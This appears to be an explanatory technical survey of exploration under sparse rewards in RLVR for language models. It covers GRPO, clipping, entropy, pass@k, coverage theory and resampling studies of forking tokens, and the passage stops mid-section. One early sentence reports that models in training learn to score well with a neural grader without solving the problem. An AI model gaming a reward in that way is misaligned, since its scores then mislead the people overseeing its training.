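# Exploration under sparse, delayed rewards in reinforcement learning of language models: the role of high-entropy decision points

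## How is a language model trained on a reward it sees only at the end?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to language models. The model writes a complete answer to a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the text of correct answers more probable and the text of wrong ones less so. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that its model R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call RLVR the standard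 recipe for teaching language models to reason.

The model receives its reward, a single number, only after finishing an answer that may run to thousands of words. It has to produce a correct answer by chance before training can make correct answers more likely, so learning depends a good deal on how varied its attempts are. Researchers disagree about where that variety should come from. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, argue that a minority of positions in the text, those where the model's probabilities are most spread out, produce nearly all of the gain. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, argue that training stalls because it eliminates valuable words that the model seldom picks, and that adding randomness everywhere makes things worse.

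### From a problem to a reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy* because it gives each possible next token a probability. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

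The *temperature* $T$ controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The program divides every score by $T$ before applying the softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Both *DeepSeek-R1* and Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 during training, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

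Suppose a model is asked how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of 15. Each multiple of 15 is in both of the first two groups and must be removed from both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 12 = 40. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a final number in a box. A checking program then returns a reward of 1 if the box contains 40 and 0 otherwise. One complete sampled answer, including the reasoning, is called a *rollout* or *trajectory*. Because the program checks only the boxed number, a rollout that counts the multiples correctly but subtracts the 6 only once arrives at 46 and receives 0, while one that reaches 40 through faulty reasoning receives 1.

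DeepSeek used a simple check instead of having a second neural network grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to learn how to score well with such a grader without solving the problem. A simple checking program can still misread a correct answer as a wrong one. To make such errors rare, *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used only problems with integer answers and rewrote others to fit. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the rewritten problem was $a+b+c$.

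In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state is the problem plus everything written so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, reports that a rollout is about 500 tokens long for school arithmetic and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The model takes that many actions before it receives its only reward.

### One step of GRPO

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem in a batch, the model samples a group of rollouts from the same prompt. Group sizes vary: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, 8 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The checker gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$. GRPO then converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the group as a whole:

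$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the divisibility problem and two of them reach 40. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Software that divides by the group size minus one gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.)

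The advantages depend only on the share of rollouts in the group that are correct. *DAPO* gives wrong answers −1 rather than 0, but the advantages are the same, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each success gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rarer successes therefore get larger advantages. A lone success among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

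GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. In a rollout that ends at 46, the correct count of 33 multiples of 3 and the faulty subtraction both get −0.58. Liu and colleagues point out that in a 3,000-token derivation, "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the decisive step. The problem of working out which steps caused the reward is called credit assignment, and GRPO does not address it. Zhang calls the equal split a crude approximation that still works for shorter rollouts.

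### What the update does to one token

Once every token has an advantage, training adjusts the parameters. For the token $o_{i,t}$ at position $t$ of rollout $i$, the *policy-gradient update* is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{A}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the problem and $o_{i,<t}$ is the text before that token. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this token becomes more probable after this text. The advantage sets the sign and the size of the move. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, a positive multiplier makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Training combines these contributions over all the tokens of many rollouts and takes a small step.

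Since the probabilities must add up to one, changing one token's probability also changes the others. At temperature 1, if the sampled token had probability $p$, its score before the softmax receives a push proportional to $\hat{A}_i(1-p)$, and the score of every other token $j$, with probability $p_j$, receives one proportional to $-\hat{A}_i\,p_j$. A correct rollout thus barely changes the score of a token that already had probability 0.99, while a token that had 0.05 gets almost the full push. Tokens that were not sampled at that position get no direct feedback, and their probabilities change only as a side effect of the push on the sampled token.

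### Old rollouts, the importance ratio and clipping

Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current model, and *off-policy* when they come from an earlier or different one. Strictly on-policy training needs fresh rollouts for every update, so many systems make several updates from each batch to reduce the number of rollouts they need. *DAPO* makes 16, the off-policy runs of Huang and colleagues make 8, and Liu and colleagues make 2. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts.

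To correct for the difference, the algorithm weights each token by the *importance ratio*, its probability now divided by its probability when the program sampled it:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{then}}}$$

The ratio starts at 1. A token that had probability 0.10 and has risen to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. Left alone, repeated updates on the same rollouts can drive the ratios far from 1 and wreck the policy. *Clipping* guards against this by replacing the plain product $r\hat{A}$ in the training objective with

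$$\min\big(r\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio $r$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further increase in probability once its ratio passes 1.2, so a token that started at a probability of 0.10 stops at about 0.12. A token with a negative advantage gets no further decrease once its ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, up for a negative advantage or down for a positive one, the update applies in full.

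Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which GRPO is based. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, and −0.39, worse than random, without clipping or any other restraint. The right limit is less settled for language models, a setting very different from simulated robotics. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for one stage of training and reported that a low limit cuts off the gradients of many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

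Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each position, which gives every token its own advantage. DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage but lets probabilities rise further than they can fall, replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, weights every token equally regardless of rollout length, and phases in a penalty for overlong answers. It also drops the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. Some of these changes are now common in implementations called GRPO. The original GRPO averages within each rollout first, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has ten times the weight of one in a 10,000-token answer, but *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries now weight all tokens equally. Many also omit the KL penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Two papers that name GRPO as their baseline may therefore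 use somewhat different algorithms.

### Entropy, pass@k and exploration

*Token entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at one position. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with probabilities $p_{t,1},\dots,p_{t,V}$ at position $t$, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats. Two equally likely tokens give $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, and 100,000 equally likely tokens give 11.5. *Policy entropy* is the average of token entropy over many positions and rollouts. It measures how varied the model's output is at a given stage of training.

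Wang and colleagues stress that entropy is a property of the position, not of the token drawn there. The same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next. A *high-entropy token*, one drawn where the probabilities are unusually spread out, therefore need not be a *low-probability token*, one that had little chance of being drawn. When two tokens are equally likely, for example, whichever is drawn had a 50 percent chance. When one token is nearly certain, an alternative with a 1 percent chance is improbable even though the position has very low entropy.

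Neither label shows whether the choice mattered. A model may give "so" and "thus" equal probability, an entropy of 0.693 nats, even when the choice doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer. In the divisibility problem, the place where a rollout subtracts 6 or 12 is a *decision point*, because a different token there changes the chance of reaching 40. Entropy can be computed from the model's probabilities alone, but finding a decision point requires evidence about what happens after each choice.

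To measure what a model can reach in several attempts, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ answers, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. Two correct answers out of eight give a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-0.25)^4 = 0.68$, is biased and on average comes out too low.

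A model can solve far more problems when it has many attempts at each. Chen and colleagues' Codex model solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. A higher sampling temperature, which makes samples more varied, helped more as the number of attempts grew. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

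RLVR depends on the same variety. The standard algorithm has no separate procedure for seeking out untried lines of reasoning, so *exploration* here means only what the model happens to sample. The step of subtracting 12 gained probability because two of the eight rollouts contained it. If the token that leads to that step had a probability of 1 percent, eight rollouts reaching that point would all miss it 92 percent of the time, and the update would then have no example of the step to reinforce.

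## Why does a single late reward make exploration hard?

A late reward makes it hard to find a correct answer at all (discovery) and to tell which of its tokens mattered (credit assignment). More rollouts help with both, but the number needed depends on different factors for each.

### Groups that teach nothing

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$. The rollouts in a group are independent, so all $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With $p$ at 1 percent and eight rollouts, this is $0.99^8 = 0.923$, so 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer and the model learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing from groups in which every rollout succeeds, so the total probability of a *zero-signal group* is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula.

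| Chance of a correct answer | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Sampling a larger group of rollouts makes at least one success more likely, but the group must be large when successes are rare. If each rollout succeeds independently with a small probability $p$, a 95 percent chance of at least one success requires about $3/p$ rollouts, or 300 when $p$ is 1 percent.

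Such problems are common in real training sets. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's openly released Qwen models 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46.6 percent of the problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model on 25.8 percent. They point out that the models may still be able to solve these problems, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt fails 32 times in a row 72 percent of the time. But the problems are hard to learn from. When they trained the small model only on the problems it hadn't solved, using GRPO with groups of eight, its average pass@1 on four mathematics tests fell from 16.1 to 14.7 percent. With groups of 16, it rose to 17.7 percent.

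By the formula, an unsolved problem contributes no reward signal of its own until a rollout happens to succeed. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this exploration stagnation, and claims that a model can never come to solve problems it could not solve at the start with reasonably many rollouts. That claim is too strong, because all problems share the same parameters, so training on the ones a model can solve may raise its chances on the others. Choosing problems more cleverly doesn't give unsolved problems a signal. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* points out that selection can only move rollouts to problems where a gradient exists. Some methods instead give the model a hint or part of a solution.

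With a KL penalty, a group of rollouts that all get the same reward still changes the model, but not toward correct answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems on which a small model got either all 512 rollouts right or all 512 wrong. When the model trained on these problems, the penalty dominated the update and mainly kept the model close to its starting point.

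It is less clear how much these groups harm the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that performance was lower when the model had a larger share of problems with only wrong answers. But a weaker model fails more problems to begin with, so the lower performance could be a cause of these groups rather than a result.

### One number for thousands of tokens

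Now take a group that does contain correct answers, such as the one for the divisibility problem, where each of the two successes got an advantage of +1.73. Suppose that all eight attempts reached the same choice from the same text, and that both successes then subtracted 12 while all six failures subtracted 6. Summed over the group, the score of the token that leads to 12 is pushed up by 2 × 1.73 = 3.46.

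The rollouts also contain choices that have no effect on the answer, such as "so" versus "thus". If each word has probability 0.5, the push on "so" is zero on average, but in any one group "so" will by chance appear more often among the successes or among the failures. The standard deviation of its push is 1.41, so training reinforces an accidental wording about 40 percent as strongly as the decisive step.

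One such accident is harmless, but a long answer has many of them. If the pushes from irrelevant choices point in unrelated directions, their combined size grows with the square root of their number. With 1,000 irrelevant choices per rollout it is about 45, and with 4,000 it is about 89, compared with 3.46 for the choice that mattered. Over many groups the accidental pushes partly cancel while the useful ones add up, which is why GRPO can learn at all. But the useful pushes take about 170 groups to match the noise from 1,000 irrelevant choices, and about 670 groups with 4,000.

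*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in general terms. The gradient from one rollout is a sum with one term per token, multiplied by the late reward, so every term is scaled by the same number. The variance of the sum grows with the length of the rollout, as in a random walk. The paper links this noise to what it calls training collapse. In its runs on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training went well for hundreds of steps, then the size of the gradient suddenly surged and the scores dropped. Li, Xu and colleagues also replaced GRPO's group average with a baseline that accounts for how much gradient each rollout has accumulated. With 4 rollouts per problem, this matched the performance of groups of 32, which suggests that much of the benefit of a large group comes from averaging out noise.

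Token count overstates the difficulty, because near-certain tokens add little noise. Under the approximation Li and colleagues use, a position with two equally likely tokens adds 0.5 on average to the accumulated squared gradient, while a position split 99 to 1 adds about 0.02. A long, mostly predictable answer can therefore be less noisy than a shorter one with more open choices.

The penalty on good steps in failed rollouts matters most for agents, which are models that act over many turns by calling tools or browsing the web. Zhang cites a programming setup in which rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a rollout fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on simulated household tasks. Between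 39 and 47 percent of the rollouts were partial successes, which received zero reward, the same as complete failures. The model succeeded on 76.7 percent of tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5 percent of those that need more than seven. Credit assignment alone can't explain this 23-point drop, because successes are also harder to find on longer tasks.

### Ten choices in a row

A small calculation shows how discovery and credit assignment make each other worse. Suppose a correct answer requires ten right choices, that the model makes each with probability 0.5, and that one wrong choice ruins the answer. The chance of success is

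$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

With groups of eight, more than 99 percent of groups have no success. Now suppose that training on other problems, where a different choice works better, pushes one of the ten probabilities down to 0.01. The chance of success becomes

$$0.5^{9} \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{51{,}200}$$

and only one group in 6,400 has a success. Nine of the ten choices are exactly as likely as before, and the solution is out of reach for practical purposes.

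Even if the model learned to make the other nine choices perfectly, it would still succeed only once in 100 attempts, because it samples the lost choice in only about 1 in 100 of the rollouts that get that far. While the other choices remain unreliable, that choice leads to a reward even less often, since everything else must also go right. The example assumes that there is only one route to the answer. If another correct solution avoids the lost choice, the model can still find that solution.

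*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) analyses such chains in general. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the right choices, and the value of a right choice depends on everything that comes after it. In the example with ten even choices, getting the first one right raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, so nearly all rollouts that start correctly still fail. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, about half of the seven failures also made the right first choice, and training penalises that choice in each of them.

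To estimate the benefit of a right choice with a typical error no larger than the benefit itself, Li's formula gives

$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2\,P}$$

rollouts that make this choice, where $p$ is the choice's own probability and $P$ is the chance that all the later choices go right. For the ninth choice this is 4 rollouts, for the sixth it is 60, and for the first it is 2,044. The cost roughly doubles with every further choice still to come. Starting extra rollouts from the choice itself doesn't remove this cost, because those rollouts have to get through the same later choices.

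Li also proves that no token can raise the expected reward by more than one minus its own probability. A token that the model already picks 99 percent of the time can add at most 0.01 to the chance of success, so any large improvement has to come from something the model rarely does. If the model made the other nine choices perfectly, taking the lost branch would raise its chance of success from 1 percent to 100 percent.

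### Coverage and the cost of search

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies whether a cleverer algorithm could find the right answer without drawing thousands of wrong ones. In its sampling-oracle framework, an algorithm can query the reward of an answer and draw answers from a model, and it learns about the model only through those draws. The number of reward queries measures how much data the algorithm needs, and the number of draws sets a minimum on its running time. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward minus a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the base model.

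Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient, which compares the best possible policy $\pi^\star$ with the base model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ a complete answer. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy always gives the one correct answer in the example of ten choices, the coefficient is 1,024, or 51,200 for a base model that lacks one of the branches. The KL penalty limits the coefficient because it keeps the best policy from moving far from the base model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

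Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in the framework faces some problems on which it must do one of two expensive things. Either it asks for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, or it makes a number of draws of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer. In the problem they construct, a single hidden answer earns the reward and the base model seldom produces it. The algorithm can keep drawing from the base model until the answer appears, or it can try out altered models until one happens to favour the answer. The number of alterations it has to try grows exponentially with $d$.

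The amount of reward data can still be small. The theory assumes that differences in reward are a linear function of the $d$ features, so the reward for one answer helps predict the rewards for answers with similar features. An algorithm that picks informative answers needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, however poor the coverage. The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the base model at first but collects rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already seen. A larger coverage coefficient increases the number of draws but not the number of rewards.

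This saving depends on the features. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which the number of rewards also has to grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient: the base model picks at random among all strings of zeros and ones, and the algorithm has no prior information about the reward. In RLVR the saving would matter less anyway. Checking a boxed integer takes almost no compute, while generating a 30,000-token answer takes a lot, so the number of draws is what limits training.

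The framework treats the model as a fixed set of features with one trainable layer on top, whereas RLVR usually trains every layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the later training of deep networks behaves as if the features were fixed, and they consider their lower bounds relevant beyond the fixed-feature case. They also assume that the trainable layer can express the best policy, which nobody can check for a real model. Many RLVR systems drop the KL penalty, which removes the upper bound on the coefficient.

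The bound assumes a method that learns only by sampling from the model, which is roughly true of GRPO. It doesn't apply if a developer puts a hint in the prompt or trains on another model's solution. The bound is also a worst-case result, based on a single problem with a hidden answer. Real training sets contain thousands of related problems, and progress on the easy ones may improve coverage of the hard ones. So the theorem shows that no sampling-only method can overcome poor coverage in every case, but not that a particular training run will fail.

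Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove a related bound for models that train without any checker. The target there is the answer $y^\star(x)$ to which the base model itself gives the highest probability, and the coverage parameter is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the number of draws it takes on average to see the target answer, averaged over problems. A few hard problems can dominate it. If the target has probability 0.5 on half the problems and 1 in 51,200 on the rest, $C$ is about 25,600. To train a model that gives the target more than half the probability on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of problems, an algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

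$$\frac{C \,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\varepsilon)\big)}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models.

The bound assumes that an algorithm can sample answers and compute their probabilities, which is easy in practice. It also assumes the same number of samples for every problem, as in standard GRPO. Huang, Block and colleagues show that adapting this number to each problem can improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$, and that deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the candidate models have additional structure. The bound applies to RLVR only by analogy, mainly because its target is the model's likeliest answer, which may be wrong, while RLVR has a checker that tests whether an answer is correct.

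### Covering each token instead of the whole answer

In the example of ten choices, the base model gives the right option a probability of 0.5 at each step, so it covers single steps much better than the complete answer. Foster and colleagues therefore define a token-level coefficient, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a next token and the base model's. This coefficient is 2 in the example, while the coefficient for whole answers is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With the lost branch, where one of the ten probabilities falls to 0.01, the coefficients rise to 100 and 51,200.

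Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the token-level coefficient even though the reward still comes only at the end. It works backward from the last token, estimating how promising each partial answer is, so it doesn't have to wait for ten right choices in a single rollout. The algorithm must be able to restart from any partial answer, which is easy when the model is only writing text. A simple linear rule on the known features must also be able to express the best policy one token at a time, which in effect means the features must already contain enough information to tell promising partial answers from hopeless ones. Foster and colleagues show that this second condition doesn't follow from a linear reward on complete answers, and no one has tested whether it holds for a real language model.

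Another way to use token-level coverage is to check the answer as the model writes it. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse problems with exactly one correct answer of $N$ tokens and $k$ options per token. They train only the last layer and assume that some setting of its weights would always score the right token above the others by some margin. If the reward comes at the end and the base model does no better than guessing, the number of reward checks can grow like $k^N$. If a perfect checker reports after each token whether the answer is right so far, the number grows like $N \times k$. For ten choices between two options, that is 20 checks instead of 1,024, leaving aside the other factors in the bounds. Perfect checkers of partial reasoning don't exist for most tasks, and most real problems have many correct answers.

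Learning from late rewards does not always take much more data than learning from step-by-step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that it takes almost as little if a single set of experience could cover what every candidate policy might do. It also constructs a two-step problem in which late rewards require exponentially more data. Both results are about the amount of data and leave open how much computing time an algorithm would need.

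### What pretraining changes

Classical reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. If an agent must take the one right action out of $k$ at each of $N$ steps, and gets a reward only at the end, acting at random succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$. A program that wrote 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular answer on average once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Researchers have developed methods for deliberately choosing informative actions, but Foster and colleagues note that in their most general form these methods take too long to run, even though they need little data.

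Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining teaches a language model to predict existing text. This makes most useless continuations very improbable, so the model doesn't start by acting at random. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in their setting, if the base model gives the correct answer a probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks grows with $1/\alpha$ instead of $k^N$.

The probabilities still multiply, but most of them are now close to one. In a 1,000-token answer, the model might give 990 of the right tokens a probability of 0.999 each and the other ten a probability of 0.5 each. The ten uncertain tokens then reduce the chance of success by a factor of 1,024, compared with 2.7 for the other 990.

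## Where in a chain of reasoning are the decisions, and does entropy find them?

If most tokens in a long answer are nearly certain, the variety among rollouts has to come from the few that are not. To measure how few there are, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME at temperature 1 and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 percent of the positions. With two possible tokens, an entropy that low means the likelier one has a probability above 99.8 percent. Only 20 percent of the positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is about what a 60–40 split between two tokens gives. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same long tail, with the 60 percent of tokens lowest in entropy adding almost nothing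 to the total.

Wang and colleagues then took the tokens that occurred more than 100 times and ranked them by average entropy. Connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because" ranked near the top, along with words that open a mathematical argument, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions ranked at the bottom. The researchers concluded that high-entropy tokens send the reasoning in different directions, and called them forking tokens.

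Some later work assumes this conclusion in its definitions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, calls every position whose entropy exceeds a threshold a "decision point". This makes the link between entropy and decisions true by definition, even though the link needs evidence.

### Changing the temperature in only some places

Wang and colleagues tested their idea by using one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature while keeping the other at 1, and measured accuracy on the two AIME sets. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the high-entropy positions improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could turn the output into nonsense.

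High temperatures produce nonsense because they shift probability to unlikely tokens even where the model is nearly certain. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, and 1,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The right token's probability falls to 0.91 at temperature 1.5 and to 0.50 at temperature 2. Even at 1.5, the model would pick a wrong token at about one in eleven such positions, so it could hardly finish a coherent sentence. An even choice between two tokens stays even at any temperature.

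The experiment therefore shows where a model tolerates randomness, but those may not be the places where its choices matter. A model can choose randomly between "so" and "thus", for example, because the rest of the reasoning doesn't depend on which one it picks. The loss from lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions is better evidence, since it suggests that always taking the most likely branch there leads to worse answers. But the temperature was lowered at a fifth of all positions together, and a small number of them could account for the drop in accuracy. The drop could also come from repetition, which low temperatures can cause.

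### How entropy misleads

Entropy doesn't show whether a choice matters, and it is also a poor measure of how close the choice is.

| Situation | Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 12 or subtract 6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Write "so" or "thus" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | No |
| One favourite and a long tail | 0.88, with 0.12 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | 1.20 | The model has nearly settled it |
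| Subtract 6 or subtract 12 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | Yes |

The distribution with the long tail has the highest entropy in the table, although one token has 88 percent of the probability and no other token has more than 0.012 percent. The most likely token contributes only 0.11 nats. The other 1.08 come from the thousand tokens in the tail, because each is so improbable. A threshold of 0.672 nats would wrongly select this position and the choice between "so" and "thus", and would miss the last row, where the correct step has a probability of 1 percent. Scores based on the gap between the two most likely tokens avoid selecting the long-tail position, but still select the choice between synonyms.

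*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a real example of near-synonyms. Entropy is high at a position where "company" and "company's" compete, but the meaning is almost the same either way. The paper therefore uses entropy only to select candidate positions, then replaces the token at each one and generates continuations to see what changes. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, also filter by entropy before testing replacements, on the grounds that uncertainty alone does not imply causal importance.

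### Resampling from one position

The direct way to test whether a token matters is to cut the response off just before it, have the model write many continuations, and record their final answers, then repeat this with the cut just after the token. The token was a fork if the mix of final answers shifts sharply between the two cuts, and it made little difference if the mix hardly changes.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this test to every token of an answer. At each position they took up to ten next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 percent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, then used a statistical model to look for positions where the distribution of answers changed abruptly. They analysed answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 30 questions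 from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens, or two dollars, per answer.

How often an abrupt change appeared depended heavily on the task. At least one appeared in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 percent of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, 27 percent of answers to school arithmetic problems, and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. In most answers without a change, the model was confident of one outcome throughout.

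Some of the forks were where one would expect them. Asked about an American actress with a certain birth date, the model was likely to give the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the fork was at the first digit of the result. The digit 9 had a probability of 54 percent, and 8, which was correct and followed from the preceding equation, had 29 percent. A search for high-entropy tokens would have found this fork, since those two probabilities alone contribute 0.69 nats. Other forks were harder to anticipate. In an arithmetic problem, the likeliest final answer changed depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote the word "by".

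With 30 continuations, an answer that comes up half the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so some apparent forks may be accidents of sampling. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models, and with 1,000 continuations on two questions. The small fluctuations mostly disappeared. Estimates from separate sets of continuations differed by about as much as sampling error predicts, and the differences shrank with the square root of the number of continuations. The mix of answers still stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by a few sharp jumps. These answers were fairly short, and nobody has done the same for a 30,000-token answer to a competition problem.

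### From tokens to sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran the test on whole sentences, which makes it practical for long answers. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The answers averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They sampled 100 continuations from the point just before each sentence.

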